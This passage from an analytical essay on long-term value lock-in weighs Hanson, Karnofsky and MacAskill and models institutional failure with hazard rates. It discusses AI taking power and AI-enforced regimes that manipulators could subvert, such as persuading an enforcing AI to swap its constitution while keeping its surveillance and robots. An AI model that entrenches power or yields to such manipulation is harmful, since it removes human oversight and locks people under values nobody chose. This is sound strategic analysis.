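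The rule has exceptions. Hanson says that some software designers seem to stop decay, mostly in small, simple systems, in stable environments, or with enormous effort. A rich institution that had halted most change in the world might have both a stable environment and the resources for that effort. Some generalist species also appear to have kept their ability to adapt for eons, though Hanson suggests that this probably required large, continual sacrifices as they evolved. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson reports computer scientist Daniel Lemire's objection that the open-source software behind the internet is a counterexample.

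### Falling and rising at once

An institution could become safer in some ways while becoming more fragile in others. A model used to study human lifespans combines both trends. According to *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy*, Siler wrote mortality in 1979 as the sum of a risk that falls after birth, a constant background risk and a risk that rises exponentially with age.

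The institution whose hazard rate starts at 1% and halves every 20 years has a 75% chance of lasting a million years. Adding a constant risk of one in a million a year, roughly the rate of the natural disasters discussed earlier, lowers that chance to 28%. The institution can no longer last forever, but it could still last long enough to count as lock-in.

If we add a risk from decay that also starts at one in a million a year but doubles every 50 years, the chance of lasting 300 years is still about 75%. The total hazard rate at that point is only about one in 15,000 a year, so the guardians would have good reason to feel confident, and nobody would have noticed the rise. But the chance of lasting 700 years is 23%, the chance of lasting 800 is less than 1%, and the institution would not reach 1,000.

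### Karnofsky, Hanson and MacAskill

Disagreements about lock-in tend to be about which of these risks would remain in a world with advanced AI. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important ever. He thinks technology could remove many of the things that have brought regimes down: ageing and death, generational turnover, rulers' limited ability to see and control what happens, and changes in climate or resources. A government might also stop looking for improvements once there was little left to improve.

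Karnofsky is less sure about competition, because even a government with total control at home could be attacked from outside. He suggests that this might end if one power gained an overwhelming lead in technology, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* similarly lists a world government, strong coordination among countries, or a strong advantage for defenders as things that could stop competitive pressure. Karnofsky says he is far from confident, and that most of his wider argument would hold without lock-in.

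Removing everything on Karnofsky's list would not bring the hazard rate to zero, because manipulation isn't on it. Competition would also make manipulation more dangerous, because a rival power can put far more resources into it than a lone dissident can. A strong military defence doesn't solve this, since a star system that nobody can invade can still receive messages, and an AI that refuses to read them may miss something it needs to know.

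In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argues that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. He also doubts that one power would take over the world. The only route he finds remotely adequate is an AI that very rapidly becomes far more capable than everyone else, and he considers that unlikely. Even a power that ruled the Earth, he adds, would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

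The point about aliens rules out "forever" but still allows lock-in to last hundreds of millions of years. The point about immortality is more serious because, if it is right, copying an AI perfectly is not enough for lock-in. But the evidence for it comes from institutions made up of people, who die and disagree, and from software that its users keep changing. None of these could consult an unchanged copy of its founder, so they are imperfect evidence about an institution that could.

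Hanson does think lock-in could happen another way. In his book, MacAskill favours a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choices, with limits on competition to protect it. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce those limits could itself lock in the world's values, much faster than competition would.

The argument in MacAskill's 2025 essay depends less on any one institution surviving. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity, though he is not confident that the events behind this estimate will happen. His concern is path-dependence, meaning that an early event can affect the distant future even if the arrangements it created keep changing. He suggests that the American founders may have had this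 kind of influence, because their liberal values have lasted in modified form for over 250 years and could shape the first AI-enforced institutions. A high failure rate is therefore less of a problem for MacAskill's claim than for the claim that an AI could enforce one constitution unchanged.

### After a failure

A lasting compromise stops the AI from enforcing the original values, but it doesn't necessarily free anybody. A dissident might persuade the AI to hold elections and give up its power, while another manipulator might replace only the constitution and keep the robots, the surveillance system and the copies of the AI.

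Unlike the founders, the second manipulator would know at least one weakness that worked and could repair it before anyone else used it. If the new regime also fell to manipulation, its successor could do the same. Robust regimes would outlast those that were easy to manipulate, so the process might end in a durable lock-in of values that nobody had chosen at the beginning. Those values might belong to whoever took over just before the AI became too robust to manipulate.

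Even a return to open change might not last. Forethought points out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Karnofsky makes the same point about governments, noting that an open society keeps getting new chances to choose lock-in and may never get out if it does so even briefly. If the yearly chance of lock-in is 0.1%, an open society has a half-life of 693 years.

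Suppose open periods average 1,000 years and lock-ins average 2,850, the mean lifetime of an institution that only just meets the 300-year standard. Society would then spend about 74% of its time locked in, under a succession of different values. Hanson suggests a looser cycle, in which civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to adapt without mass death and fragmentation.

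Karnofsky describes a possible future in which the world stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people have acted to prevent lock-in. If they gave that job to an AI, it would also be a value-enforcing AI, and everyone who wanted to lock in their own values would have a reason to manipulate it.
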